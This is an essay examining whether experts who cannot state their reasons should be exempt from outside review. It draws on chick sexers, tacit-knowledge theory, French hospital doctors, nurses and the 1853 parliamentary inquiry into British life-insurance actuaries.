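# Appeals to ineffable expertise as a shield against accountability

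## What an appeal to ineffable expertise claims

An appeal to ineffable expertise is the argument that a judgment should be exempt from outside review because the person who made it cannot put the reasons for it into words. Doctors, actuaries, judges, police officers and fingerprint examiners have all made some version of it, usually when somebody proposed a rule, a checklist or an audit. The argument starts from the true premise that people have skills they cannot describe, some of which are very good. One small part of the poultry trade shows most clearly how far that premise supports the conclusion.

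Egg producers have no use for male chicks, which eat as much as females and never lay. Outward signs of sex, such as the cock's comb, take about a month to appear, but professional chick sexers sort the birds within hours of hatching. They squeeze open the vent and look, for about half a second, at a bump the size of a pinhead. A good sexer handles around 1,000 birds an hour and gets more than 98 per cent of them right, though many sexers cannot say how they do it. In *The art of chicken sexing*, Horsey (2002) repeats one sexer's remark about a particular bird: "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel."

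Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, tried to find out what the sexers were seeing. The two psychologists interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed some 55 million chicks in fifty years, and asked him to circle the part that mattered in each of a set of photographs. They found a simple difference of outline inside the circles, where the male bump bulges and the female one is flat or hollow. They described this on a single sheet, comparing the male shape to a ball or a watermelon and the female shape to an upside-down pine tree. Then 36 students and academics who had never sexed a chick sorted 18 photographs, half of them male. One group read the sheet for about a minute and sorted the pictures again in a new order, and their score rose from 60.5 to 84 per cent. The others tried again without the sheet and fell from 59 to 54 per cent. Five professionals, with an average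 of 24 years in the job, scored 72 per cent on the same pictures.

This does not mean that a minute's reading beats 24 years of practice. The photographs came from 1940s articles on rare and difficult types. The professionals were used to live birds, whose vents they could press to make the bump move, and one misleading picture fooled all five. Biederman and Shiffrar thought their trainees were highly unlikely to match a professional in a hatchery, where the work also takes deft hands. The pattern of errors is better evidence than the scores that the sheet captured a good part of what the experts were doing. Before the novices read it, the pictures they got right bore little relation to the ones the professionals got right (a correlation of 0.21, where 1 would be a perfect match). Afterwards the correlation was 0.82, and the novices had begun to miss the same birds as the experts. None of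 the professionals could remember seeing such a diagram in training, though some did describe males as "round" and females as "pointy".

Hatcheries had never needed the diagram to know which sexers were good. In the 1960s, one hatchery paid its sexers a cent for each correct bird and charged them 35 cents for each mistake, so a sexer had to be right about 97% of the time to break even. When colleagues disagreed about a chick, they cut it open to check its sex.

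### Knowledge that people cannot tell

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses but has not put into words, and perhaps cannot. The term comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, whose *Tacit Knowing* (1962) began from the "things that we know but cannot tell", such as how to keep one's balance on a bicycle. In Polanyi's account, a skilled person relies on many small particulars while attending to the whole they make up. If the person attends to one particular instead, it loses its meaning. Polanyi also often used the example of faces, since most people can pick out a friend among thousands but cannot say how. Thornton (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, points out that this leaves the "cannot" unclear. It could mean that nobody will ever put the knowledge into words, or only that nobody can put all of it into words at once.

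The sociologist Harry Collins classified tacit knowledge by what makes it hard to put into words. Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the human body. Skilled typists, for example, slow down when they think about the keys. Polanyi gave a formula for keeping a bicycle upright: to correct a lean of angle α at speed v, turn towards the lean on a curve whose radius is proportional to v²/α. No rider can use it, but Collins thinks a robot with quick enough reactions might. Collective tacit knowledge comes from living in a society, as with a master baker's sense of how much a loaf can vary and still be acceptable. Collins sees no way to write that down with what anyone knows now.

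The remaining kind, relational tacit knowledge, matters most to a dispute about review. Collins writes in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* that it is tacit "for no deep reason". Someone is keeping a secret, or has not realised what the other person needs to hear. Whoever has the knowledge could explain it, at least a piece at a time. Until then, it seems to everyone else just like the deeper kinds. In the 1970s, Collins watched British laboratories struggle to copy a new type of laser. No scientist managed it from written sources alone, and everyone who succeeded had learned something essential in person. Collins later concluded that much of this knowledge was relational.

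Most real jobs mix all three kinds, so an expert who says "I can't explain it" may be right about one part of the work and choosing not to explain another. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, argues that professions can use the blurred line between tacit and explicit knowledge to preserve their autonomy. According to Nielsen (2002), in *The Concept of Tacit Knowledge*, Polanyi developed the concept partly to keep science free of outside control, and Swedish researchers later revived it to protect workplaces from computerisation. These political uses don't make the idea false, since cyclists really cannot say how they balance, but they are a reason to ask each time what somebody is using it for.

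### Two ways of answering for a decision

Accountability means having to answer for one's conduct to someone who can question it, judge it and attach consequences. It is easily confused with transparency, which Nguyen's *Transparency is Surveillance* defines as making information about one's activities available for others to use. The hatchery's sexers were accountable without being transparent, since their employer docked their pay without knowing the reasons for their judgements.

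That was outcome review, which checks how decisions turned out, whether or not anyone explained them. Process review checks whether the expert followed the required steps or gave reasons. An expert who truly cannot state reasons will have difficulty with a review that demands them, but reviewers can still count that expert's right and wrong answers.

Counting also has weaknesses. It misses outcomes that nobody checks. Some sexers told Biederman and Shiffrar that they could hide a possible mistake by putting a doubtful chick among the males, where presumably nobody would rear it to find out. A score can also mislead without context. The professionals' 72 per cent looks poor to readers who don't know how hard the photographs were, and judging their difficulty takes some knowledge of chicks.

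### The argument step by step

Set out in full, the appeal goes like this:

1. I cannot state my grounds.
2. So no rule can replace me.
3. So outsiders cannot judge me.
4. So there should be no outside review.

People rarely make all of these claims at once. In *Clinical judgement and the medical profession*, Kienle and Kiene (2011) argue that because skilled doctors know more than they can say, their knowledge "cannot be replaced by formalization", and they complain of extensive external regulation. Yet they also want doctors to spell out their criteria and submit their observations to the criticism of colleagues, so they stop well short of asking for doctors to be left alone. *The Position of the Soviet Physician* describes the usual professional version of the claim about outsiders, which is that the work is so complex that only members of the profession can judge new entrants or each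 other's misdeeds.

"No rule can replace me" does not follow from "I cannot state my grounds" unless nobody else can state them either and no different rule would do the job as well. For the sexers, the first condition was largely false, since two psychologists wrote down much of what the sexers had never seen on paper. Only a comparison of performance can establish the second. Thornton (2006) gives the best philosophical defence of the inference in *Tacit knowledge as the unifying factor in evidence based medicine*. Thornton draws on Wittgenstein to argue that someone must always judge what counts as following a guideline correctly, and that a further guideline for doing so would also require judgment. This seems right, and it means that medicine will never run on rules alone. But the argument applies equally to good and bad judgment, so it cannot show that a particular doctor does better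 than the guideline on a particular kind of case.

The step from there to "outsiders cannot judge me" assumes that judging a decision means following the reasoning behind it. The philosopher Alvin Goldman rejects this. A juror who did not see the crime can still find out whether a witness was present and has good eyesight. Goldman's *Experts* (2001) lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson might use to choose between rival experts: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals such as formal credentials, signs of interest or bias, and track records. If an expert cannot explain a decision, the layperson loses the arguments but still has the other four. *Limits to legibility*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that people who cannot give their reasons can usually at least describe the experience that trained their judgment.

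Goldman also separates esoteric statements, which a layperson cannot check, from exoteric ones, which a layperson can check at the time or later. "This chick is male" is esoteric on the day of hatching, but a month later anybody can check by looking for the comb. So the missing premise is true only where no later event settles the matter, or where only an insider can recognise a good result. Such work exists, and Collins's baker may be an example. An expert who makes this argument therefore has to explain why nobody could ever check the results, and explaining why the reasons are hard to put into words does not do that.

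Even if outsiders judge badly, the conclusion that there should be no outside review depends on a further premise, that their review would do more harm than its absence. Nguyen makes the strongest case for something like this premise. Experts who must justify themselves to the public may invent presentable reasons for what they would have done anyway, but they may also start to choose only actions they can defend in lay terms, and so stop using the finer part of their skill. Nguyen's example is Charity Navigator, an American organisation that for years rated charities largely by how little they spent on overheads. Donors found the measure sensible, and charities competed on it until some had too few staff to work properly.

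The example is a stronger objection to bad measures than to checking in general, since overheads show what a charity spends but little about what it achieves. Nguyen does not ask for experts to be exempt from scrutiny. On Nguyen's view, constant scrutiny suits cases where there is good reason to suspect corruption but may do too much harm elsewhere, and the best anyone can get is a painful compromise. Experts can also be reviewed without leaving the task to the general public; for example, a hatchery that distrusts its chick sexers can hire one from another firm to check their work.

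Without outside review, accountability depends on the profession policing itself. *The Professional Dominance Perspective, Revisited* (Wolinsky, 1988) describes the sociologist Eliot Freidson's view that society grants a profession autonomy on the understanding that it will do so. Once the profession has that autonomy, nobody else can tell if it stops policing itself.

### Skill and sincerity

The expert may or may not have the skill, and may or may not make the claim sincerely, which gives four possibilities. Strategic opacity means leaving grounds unstated because stating them would expose the expert to challenge or control.

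| | The claim is sincere | The claim is strategic |
|---|---|---|
| **Skill is present** | The expert performs well and cannot say how | The expert performs well and could say more, but prefers not to |
| **Skill is absent** | The expert believes in an ability that a test would not confirm | The expert knows, or suspects, that there is nothing to explain |

Honesty is weak evidence of competence, as the chick-sexing experiment suggests. The novices who never saw the sheet did little better than chance, but their judgments were consistent. Their first and second rounds correlated at 0.87 across the pictures, so they mostly misjudged the same birds both times. Many seem to have taken any prominent bump as the sign of a male, which is right often enough to feel like insight. They weren't bluffing, but a stable, sincere hunch can still be nearly worthless. The person who has it may be unable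 to tell, because introspection reveals how sure they feel but very little about how often they are right.

Feedback would correct this, but people in some positions get hardly any. Nielsen discusses a nurse who told an interviewer that she could not justify her diagnoses of psychosis to doctors, but was never wrong. She may have been right, but Nielsen's alternative explanation is that she worked where nobody could contradict her classification, so her experience would have been the same either way. Nielsen also retells a story that supports trusting such intuition. A nurse of thirty years' experience felt that something was amiss with a patient recovering from surgery. A young doctor found nothing and scolded her for calling, and the patient died that night. She may well have seen something real, but one remembered success doesn't show how often she was worried and the patient was fine.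 Freidson thought that whole professions could drift into the same condition, with a "self-deceiving vision of the objectivity and reliability" of their knowledge, and attributed this more to the structure of autonomy than to the character of the members.

Skilled people have ordinary reasons to keep quiet. What they know may be worth money as long as competitors lack it. Nielsen notes that talk of tacit knowledge helps to keep non-members from taking over a profession's work. Even an excellent sexer makes mistakes, and might prefer that nobody traced them. Skill in one part of a job can also shield from scrutiny another part where the expert does no better than a rule would. The sociologists Jamous and Peloille call the part left to personal judgment indeterminacy and the part that can be written down technicality, and an expert has an interest in how the work is divided between them. Tests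 of skill alone cannot detect this kind of concealment, because a sexer with a secret method and one who honestly doesn't know how they do it could both score 99 per cent.

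## French hospital doctors and the theory of indeterminate judgment

The terms indeterminacy and technicality come from *Professions or Self-Perpetuating Systems?* (1970), a study of the reform of France's university hospitals. In it, Jamous and Peloille argued that senior doctors had protected their position by presenting their work as a matter of personal judgment. Their theory explains why people appeal to ineffable expertise and predicts which members of an occupation will do so.

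### The bedside and the laboratory

In the early nineteenth century, doctors in the university hospitals treated patients, taught students and did research on the same wards. Atkinson (1976), in *The clinical experience*, summarises Jamous and Peloille's account of how this arrangement broke down. As laboratory science developed, the hospital clinicians lost their monopoly over medical knowledge. Most of the new researchers had no access to the best hospital posts, and the two groups struggled for supremacy within the profession. The clinicians appealed to their bedside experience and treated the ability to see what was wrong with a patient as a personal quality of the doctor, which Jamous and Peloille call "virtuality". Students could not learn it from a book, so they had to serve an apprenticeship under a doctor who had it. The apprenticeship also gave senior clinicians a large say in who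 would succeed them.

The French state reorganised the system in 1958 through the Debré reform, a set of three ordinances and a decree. According to the French hospital federation FHF (2024), these created the regional university hospitals and changed medical studies. Jamous attributed the reform to an active minority who advised the government and could channel the discontent of groups at the margins. According to Déplaude's *La fin de la sélection* (2021), the reformers disliked how competitive hospital examinations picked out the future elite in stages and left students who failed to win a junior hospital post, as an *externe*, with much poorer practical training. They planned to hold lectures and practical classes inside the hospitals. They seem to have agreed with the clinicians that doctors learn at the bedside, but objected that many students learned too little there.

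Chauvenet (1973), in *Idéologies et statuts professionnels chez les médecins hospitaliers*, found that power among hospital doctors remained unequal as technology increased, even though they had come to depend on technical systems and on one another's specialties. Administrators who tried to rationalise the work tended to make those inequalities permanent.

Hardy (2017) asks whether students at the bedside learn from the patient, and what their teachers are training them to see. Atkinson's fieldwork in Edinburgh partly answers this. Atkinson followed medical students through their first year on the wards and watched one doctor take twelve of them to a woman's bed. The doctor asked a student to take her history and told her not to "give anything away". The student learned that she had bled heavily after childbirth, had become sluggish and could not stand the cold. From this he diagnosed Simmonds'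 disease, a failure of the pituitary gland, and the doctor, who had known the patient for years, confirmed it.

This teaching case was presumably clearer than most, but a beginner had still diagnosed it from three facts that anybody could write down. The exercise was also a blind test, because the examiner knew the right answer and the student did not. Somebody could have tested the senior clinicians in the same way that they tested their students.

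Another of Atkinson's scenes shows how the same skill can be explicit in one occupation and tacit in another. During a strike, an operating-theatre sister taught the students how to prepare for surgery, including how long to scrub, which soaps to use and how to turn off the taps with their elbows. She said that nurses were routinely taught all this, but medical students had to pick it up for themselves, and young doctors often ended up asking a busy nurse. Much of it was what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge, because somebody could have explained it but usually nobody did. Some of it was also physical skill, and the students still could not get their gloves on after a clear demonstration.

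### The dilemma

Jamous and Peloille thought that every occupation involves both indeterminacy (judgment) and technicality (rules), and that professions have a high ratio of the first to the second. Judgment has no obvious unit, so the ratio is more a way of comparing occupations than a number anyone could calculate. Traynor, Boland and Buus (2010) describe the dilemma that follows from it in *Autonomy, evidence and intuition*.

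Suppose a doctor justifies a prescription with a rule, such as giving a drug whenever a blood test exceeds a certain level. A manager can check whether the doctor followed the rule. A nurse can also apply it, and the hospital may prefer that because nurses cost less. The more of their work doctors explain with rules, the more of it other people can inspect or take over.

The doctor can avoid this by stressing the part of the work that no rule covers and the special qualities it demands. But then the doctor has little answer to a rival who claims the same qualities. If a feel for the patient is what matters, a nurse who spends all day on the ward may have a better one, and so may a healer with no medical training. Traynor and colleagues add that a group that relies too heavily on indeterminacy may lose its ability to make predictions in its own field, which is much of what patients want from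 a doctor.

Rivals of this kind are now common. Eriksen and Andreassen (2025), in *Symposium*, describe Eva Krick's work on "citizen expertise", which people claim based on experience rather than training. Eriksen and Andreassen point out that professionals rely on experience too. A doctor whose authority rests on having seen diabetics for twenty years cannot easily dismiss a patient who has had diabetes for thirty. But Krick notes that citizen experts often lack credentials and a track record. Doctors therefore have an advantage, but it comes from credentials and track records, which other people can check.

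The dilemma doesn't affect everyone in an occupation equally. Jamous and Peloille predicted that elites would resist technical reform by asserting indeterminacy, while low-status groups and those on the fringes of a powerful profession would promote reform. Elites are already recognized for their judgment, and rules let others challenge it. People without the right post or teacher have less to lose from rules, and can use them to show competence that the elite might otherwise refuse to recognize.

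### Why neither extreme is safe

Andrew Abbott came to a similar view of the extremes in *The System of Professions* (1988), which explains how occupations compete for jurisdiction, the recognised right to do a kind of work and to judge who does it well. *What Are the Issues of Focusing on Irreducible Uncertainties in Professional Work?* (Champy, 2018) summarises his argument. Abbott uses the term inference for the reasoning that connects the diagnosis of a problem to its treatment. Work that needs no inference becomes mechanical, and competitors can copy it. If the work needs a great deal of inference, the connection between problem and treatment looks so uncertain that the public may stop believing in it. Abstract knowledge also protects a profession from outsiders, but it cannot make up for an unconvincing connection.

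Results matter more in Abbott's theory than in the dilemma. Abbott estimates that people who work alongside a profession take two or three years to shift tasks towards whoever does them effectively, while the public takes ten to twenty years to notice and the law takes twenty to fifty. In the meantime a profession may keep work that others do better, which is what Abbott means by professional power. The theory is weak where it assumes that colleagues will see failures. Champy observes that legal protection makes sense only where clients have great difficulty telling who is competent. If colleagues have the same difficulty, tasks may never begin to shift.

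Magali Sarfatti Larson's *The Rise of Professionalism* (1977) helps to explain why no profession can rely on indeterminacy alone. A profession sells a service, and buyers have to recognise it as the same service whoever provides it. Universities make this possible by teaching every recruit the same standardised knowledge. A profession's elite may therefore want rules for training new members but object to them when somebody proposes to inspect its own work. Sarfatti Larson later revised some of this argument in *Professions today*, where she sets out what was wrong with the book and asks whether scholars should still study professions separately from other knowledge-based occupations.

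In 1985 Freidson described how professions can accept outside controls without giving up much. Under pressure, they divide into layers, and some roles shield the core work from people who want to control it. Alvehus, Avnoon and Oliver (2021), in *‘It’s complicated’*, connect this with a study of independent treatment centres in the United Kingdom, where elite doctors promoted "new" ways of working while still defending their territory. Such doctors influence which measurements managers use and how they interpret them. Alvehus and colleagues call one result "opaque transparency". For example, consultancies and universities ask staff to record their hours, and the staff underreport or game the figures. A profession can therefore escape the dilemma in a third way, by agreeing to a rule while keeping the right to interpret it.

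In *Professionalism* (2001), Freidson contrasted professional control with control by markets and by managers. Professional control suits work whose quality is so ambiguous that only the people who do it can evaluate it. The professional model therefore rests on the premise that only insiders can judge. Freidson called the pure forms of all three kinds of control "pipe-dreams", but he did not conclude that outsiders should run everything.

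### Talk about work and the work itself

In *Medical mystique* (1977), Atkinson, Margaret Reid and Peter Sheldrake criticized the theory as ambiguous, according to Traynor and colleagues. The ratio might measure how much of a job really depends on judgment, or how much professionals talk as if it does.

This matters a great deal to the prediction about elites. Suppose a hospital gives its routine cases to junior doctors and nurses and sends the puzzling ones to a senior consultant. The consultant's work will then require more judgment than anyone else's, and a complaint that rules don't fit it may be accurate. But a consultant with an ordinary mix of cases might make the same complaint to protect a privileged position. An observer can't distinguish the two situations just by listening to consultants, and would have to check how well a rule did on their cases.

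According to Traynor (2009), in *Indeterminacy and technicality revisited*, later writers thought the ratio more useful for analysing professional ideology than for examining the content of work. Used this way, the theory can still explain why doctors talk as they do, but it no longer explains how much of medicine people could write down.

### Two tests on medicine and nursing

Traynor applied the theory to the evidence-based movement, which gained strength in the 1990s and pressed clinicians to rely on research findings and the guidelines drawn from them. Consistent with Jamous and Peloille's prediction, a relatively low-status medical specialty was the first to promote the movement, and nursing, which was still trying to establish itself as a profession, was more enthusiastic than medicine about defining its work in formal, technical terms.

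Other research on nursing suggests why rules might appeal to a group with less status. Sylvia Walby and June Greenwell studied doctors and nurses in a British health service in the early 1990s and found that nurses often understood professionalism as working to agreed standards. Researchers in Iowa catalogued 486 nursing interventions in meticulous detail. They worried that hospital administrators could not see clearly what nurses did. Nurses also had a particular reason to be wary of intuition, since many of their leaders had spent decades trying to separate the occupation from the supposed irrationality of women healers. Talk of instinct that may sound wise from a consultant risks confirming that prejudice when it comes from a nurse.

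The theory does not fit perfectly, because nurses as well as doctors objected that evidence-based practice could not take account of the subtle expertise in everyday decisions. The comparison also covers only two occupations, and their history was known before anyone applied the theory to it. The specialists who began the movement may have wanted higher status, but they may also have thought research was a better guide than habit.

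In 2008, Traynor, Boland and Buus ran three lunchtime focus groups at a London university with 26 nurses who were taking courses in cancer care, safeguarding children, and reproductive and sexual health. The nurses had been qualified for an average of 10.4 years. The researchers asked them what influenced their clinical decisions and what they did when research and experience conflicted.

When a group member made a strong claim for either intuition or rules, the others tended to soften it. In the reproductive health group, one nurse brought up the feeling that something is wrong with a patient. Another said it was dangerous to base a decision on that feeling. They agreed that it can prompt a nurse to ask more questions, and the nurse who had objected added that experience sharpens instinct, so that it is "not just sort of a floaty feeling".

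Nurses treated guidelines similarly. One in the safeguarding group said official advice was against sponging a child with tepid water, but she could hardly forbid parents to do it, and added, "I think it works." Another said nurses could not stop each time to ask what the guidelines required. The nurses valued guidelines, partly for legal protection and for support in arguments with other professionals, but thought it impossible to follow them exactly.

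The nurses treated personal experience as the final authority on when to trust a hunch and when to depart from a guideline. Traynor and colleagues conclude that this let the nurses claim autonomy while protecting it from outside criticism. Relying on experience sounds more reasonable than appealing to pure intuition, but it has the same problem. The nurse who thought sponging worked may have been right, and she may have had good reasons not to quarrel with parents. But her experience could not settle whether sponging worked unless she had some way of knowing how the children would have done without it.

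The study is a weaker test of the theory than it appears. According to the theory, professionals stress indeterminacy and low-status groups favour technicality. Nurses are professionals with relatively low status, so the theory could have accommodated either answer. The nurses avoided both extremes, which fits the dilemma well, but ordinary good sense would also explain it. They also saw heavy workloads, rather than rules or intuition, as the main threat to their autonomy. In a second article on the same groups, *Professional autonomy in 21st century healthcare* (2010), Traynor, Boland and Buus acknowledge that the theory explains the retreat from extreme claims but not the full range of what the nurses said.

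The researchers acknowledge that the participants were volunteers on professional courses, that each specialty had only one group, and that poor sound made some recordings hard to transcribe. They also analysed the discussions as performances of a professional identity, and had little interest in whether the nurses really made decisions as they described. That is a sensible response to Atkinson's criticism, but it means the study cannot show whether the nurses' experience was any good.

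### The case for irreducible uncertainty

Champy thinks that sociologists have been too quick to treat the defence of judgment as self-interest. Some work involves situations so singular and complex that neither rules nor science can settle what to do. Champy uses Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom to describe the reasoning such work needs. People who reason this way draw on whatever science is available, examine every side of the case, and accept that their decision may turn out to be wrong.

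Medicine is Champy's main example. The editorial *Complexity, Routines, and Reflexivity in Professional Work* explains that even patients with the same precise diagnosis may need different treatments because of their other diseases, allergies or general fitness. An aggressive treatment that suits someone with decent housing may be useless and dangerous for someone who is homeless. Doctors may also have to choose between aims, such as giving a dying patient more time or more comfort. A clinical trial can estimate how much of each a treatment would provide, but it can't determine which matters more.

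Champy uses the theory of indeterminate judgment to answer Freidson, who criticised doctors in 1970 because their practices varied so much and went beyond what their scientific knowledge could justify. Champy replies that anyone who has to act when scientific knowledge is insufficient will go beyond it, and that such a decision need not be arbitrary. This is a fair defence of some variation, but doctors may also differ because some are out of date or careless.

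The history of American medicine partly supports Champy. American doctors won their first legal protections at the end of the nineteenth century, when medical science was still undeveloped and they were modest about what they could cure. In 1893 Johns Hopkins University gave scientific research and clinical instruction equal importance in its medical training, and devoted two of the four years to practice. William Osler, one of its leading doctors, wanted "no teaching without a patient for a text". Atkinson thought Jamous and Peloille's account of French medicine would apply in many places with minor modifications, but at Johns Hopkins an elite promoted laboratory research and bedside teaching together.

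Champy also has evidence that measurement can displace judgment. In the 1980s and early 1990s, juries for public building competitions in France discussed the merits of rival designs at length and accepted that they could not rank them objectively. By the early 2000s, a technical committee was measuring how far each design's floor areas differed from the specification. The juries deliberated for less time, and some chairmen told them to be as objective as possible. Floor area is easy to measure accurately, but juries presumably also care about the quality of the building.

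None of this prevents professionals from stating their grounds. A doctor who is unsure what will happen can still explain that a treatment has a one in three chance of working, that the alternatives are worse and that the patient wants to try it. Champy complains that professionals often get no chance to explain their decisions. Psychiatrists have been blamed for releasing patients who later became violent, even though a reasonable decision can end badly. Champy accepts that professionals should answer for their decisions but wants the people who judge them to allow for uncertainty, which is in effect a request for better review of how decisions are made.

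Outcome review can also allow for uncertainty if it covers enough cases. A reviewer can infer little about a psychiatrist's judgment from one patient who turns violent after release, but could infer more from the results of several hundred releases. Champy's point about singular cases is still a serious difficulty, because two psychiatrists may see very different patients and weigh liberty against safety differently. A reviewer who ignored this could easily punish the one who took the harder cases.

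The Université de Montréal has tried to test judgment without treating every case as if it had one right answer. Its script concordance tests present medical students with ill-defined cases and give credit for each answer according to how many members of an expert panel chose it. These tests improve on multiple-choice questions that allow no doubt, but they measure agreement with experts, who can all make the same mistake, as the chick sexers sometimes did.

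### Who gains and who is right

Jamous and Peloille's theory helps show who gains when a profession says that nobody can write its judgment down. In France, the claim favoured clinicians who already held the best hospital posts and trained their successors by apprenticeship. But the theory cannot show whether those clinicians saw things at the bedside that the laboratory missed. If an elite would make the claim just as readily without the skill as with it, hearing the claim should not change an outsider's estimate of whether the elite has the skill.

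The laboratory researchers who wanted reform also had careers to advance, but their ambition is not evidence that their tests were poor. Finding out whose diagnoses were more accurate would have required giving the clinicians and the researchers the same patients, then comparing both sets of diagnoses with what the patients turned out to have.

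## British life-insurance actuaries before Parliament, 1853

An actuary works out what a life-insurance company, or "life office", should charge its customers and how much it must keep to pay their claims. Checking a Victorian actuary's judgment might have taken decades. In 1853 a House of Commons committee considered whether Parliament could protect the public by setting rules for actuaries' work. Leading actuaries told the committee that no rule could replace their judgment.

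### Why customers could not tell whether an office was sound

The risk of dying rises with age, but a typical customer paid the same premium every year for life, which was more than the risk justified in youth and less than it justified in old age. Hendriks explained in *On the First Parliamentary Committee on Insurance* that part of every early payment was money for later years, which the office had to hold and invest for as long as eighty years. A growing office collects many premiums and pays few claims, so it can be insolvent and still have plenty of cash.

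In the debate recorded in Hansard's *Assurance Associations*, James Wilson, who proposed the committee on the government's behalf, told the Commons that people with life policies could hardly move, whatever doubts they had. He said that people who distrusted a bank could close their accounts, and that a fire policy ran for only a year. British customers were paying about £5 million a year in life-insurance premiums, nearly as much as the income tax raised.

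An act of 1844 required new companies to register and file an annual balance sheet, but the registrar had no power to demand a better one than he was given. The Spectator's *Assurance Associations* printed one from the Anchor Life Assurance Company and said a blank sheet of paper would have been just as informative. The balance sheet gave total receipts, total expenditure, and a single figure each for liabilities and assets, both £109,715 15s 7d.

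### What the actuaries said

Experienced actuaries from reputable offices argued that nobody could define an objective procedure for assessing a company, according to Surfing Complexity's *Book review trust in numbers* (2024). The review quotes *Trust in Numbers* (1995), in which the historian Theodore Porter summarizes their argument that precision was "not attainable through actuarial methods" and that uniform rules imposed by the state might yield "uniform errors".

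About ten years earlier, the actuary Charles Ansell had told another committee he feared that the post of government actuary would go to a gifted mathematician fresh from university and "without any experience whatever". Such a person, he said, could give no sound opinion on a practical matter such as premiums. Ansell was defending his profession's jurisdiction, much as the French clinicians defended theirs against laboratory science.

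When the 1853 committee asked Samuel Ingall about the accuracy of companies' financial reports, he replied, "I think the best security is the character of the parties giving them." The Encyclopedia of Actuarial Science's *History of Actuarial Profession* (2004) quotes this reply along with an assurance from William Farr, a government statistician, that "actuaries are gentlemen".

Ingall's answer is much weaker than the argument about uniform errors. An auditor can check the cash at the bank regardless of the actuary's character, and customers had no good way to judge that character. Wilson had read the Commons an official's account of an earlier fraud, in which four men with no credit or education passed for four years as a company with £1 million of capital. They took more than £200,000 from the public, mostly from people of modest income.

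Some actuaries wanted reform. In April 1853 the Institute of Actuaries, then five years old, passed resolutions calling for it. The editors of its journal, who reprinted *The report from the Select Committee on Assurance Associations*, were gratified that the committee's recommendations matched the resolutions so closely. In a footnote they called opposition within the profession to one such measure "suicidal".

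Hendriks, an actuary himself, thought the fixed rule proposed by the committee was too lenient. It would have required a new office to have at least £10,000 of paid-up capital, while New York required the equivalent of £25,000 or more. Hendriks also worked for the Globe, an old company, and a high minimum would have hurt its newer rivals most. He estimated that offices founded before 1844 had on average more than £100,000 of paid-up capital, while those founded since had less than £10,000.

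### How two honest actuaries can disagree

As a simplified example of the judgment involved, suppose an office has £250,000 in hand and 10,000 customers, each insured for £100 and paying £2 a year. The customers joined when they were young and are now older. To find out whether the office has enough money, the actuary estimates what all future claims are worth today and subtracts what all future premiums are worth today. The difference is the reserve the office needs.

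Both values depend on the share of customers who die each year, *q*, and the interest rate the office earns, *i*. If neither changes, £1 payable at the end of the year in which a customer dies is worth *q*/(*q* + *i*) today. A premium of £1 a year for the rest of the customer's life, starting now, is worth (1 + *i*)/(*q* + *i*). Real death rates rise with age, so actuaries use a mortality table instead of a single *q*, but the reasoning is the same.

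If 4 per cent of customers die each year and the office earns 4 per cent, the claims are worth half of £1 million and the premiums are worth 13 times £20,000. The office needs £240,000 and has £10,000 to spare, which its directors might pay out as a bonus. Small changes in either assumption turn the surplus into a deficit:

| Deaths a year | Interest | Value of claims | Value of premiums | Reserve needed | Result with £250,000 |
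|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4% | £500,000 | £260,000 | £240,000 | £10,000 surplus |
| 4% | 3% | £571,400 | £294,300 | £277,100 | £27,100 deficit |
| 4.5% | 4% | £529,400 | £244,700 | £284,700 | £34,700 deficit |

Nobody in 1853 could know what investments would earn in 1880, so the actuaries were right that a valuation needed judgment. They also made a good point about uniform errors. If the law had fixed the rate at 4 per cent and investments had earned 3, every office that relied on the legal rate would have been short of money at the same time. Actuaries who chose their own rates might all have made the same mistake, but some would probably have been more cautious.

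However, all this judgment results in a few numbers, which the public can learn without sharing whatever tacit knowledge went into choosing them. An actuary may be unable to explain fully why 3 per cent seems safer than 4, but can easily tell people that the rate used was 3. Anyone who can do the arithmetic can then repeat the valuation at another rate.

### From the committee to the 1870 act

The committee agreed that Parliament could not prescribe a fixed form of account, but it wanted more security than good character alone. It recommended that every office value its assets and liabilities at least once every five years and register the results. In the years between, offices would file figures for their premiums, expenses and investments, along with the mortality table and interest rate used to calculate premiums. The Spectator's writer thought the weight of the evidence favoured such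 disclosure, with the public relying on the good faith of directors and actuaries for its accuracy.

The committee had also found less fraud than Wilson expected. He had told the Commons that only 59 of the 335 offices projected since 1844 survived, but the committee counted 96 out of 311, and some of the others had merged. *The Third Period of Assurance*, which The Spectator published a week after its first article, argued that customers' caution checked unsound companies better than any statute could, because nobody would take on a heavy premium without confidence in the office. It warned that customers would stop being careful if Parliament seemed to guarantee the offices. It also said that no office had yet failed to pay a lawful policy. This was weak evidence about the offices founded under the 1844 act, since they were all less than ten years old and most of their claims were still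 decades away.

Parliament did not pass the separate insurance law that the committee wanted. It repealed the 1844 act in 1856 but revived it for insurance companies a year later (Rawlings, *A Sacred Trust for the Future*, 2018), which put them back under the law the committee had condemned. Insurance offices also bought and sold one another, so customers could end up depending on a company they had never chosen. Times Fire, for example, acquired an office called the Beacon and then sold it to the Albert.

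The Albert failed in 1869, and Parliament passed the Life Assurance Companies Act the following year. The act required each office to have an actuary investigate its finances at set intervals. The office then had to send its accounts, and an abstract of the actuary's report in a prescribed form, to the Board of Trade, the government department responsible for commerce. Actuaries could still choose their own methods, mortality tables and interest rates, but they had to disclose them. This arrangement became known as "freedom with publicity".

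The 1870 act took a middle course between fixed rules and no review. Under fixed rules, the state chooses the assumptions, and a careful actuary may have to use a figure that seems wrong. Without review, the actuary chooses them and outsiders never learn which ones. The act let actuaries choose their assumptions without first proving them right, but rivals, journalists and other actuaries could see the choices and object.

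Disclosure also let people check an office's results much sooner. It would take decades to learn whether an office would pay all its claims, but after a few years anyone could compare the interest it had assumed with the interest it had earned. That comparison was probably more useful to an ordinary customer than a long explanation of the actuary's reasoning.

### What officials found in the returns

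Two Board of Trade officials, Malcolm and Hamilton, examined the first returns. In August 1874 The Spectator reported their calculation that all the companies together earned average interest of about 4.43 per cent. They thought an office should assume even 4 per cent only "with great hesitation, if at all", because loans might go bad and returns might fall.

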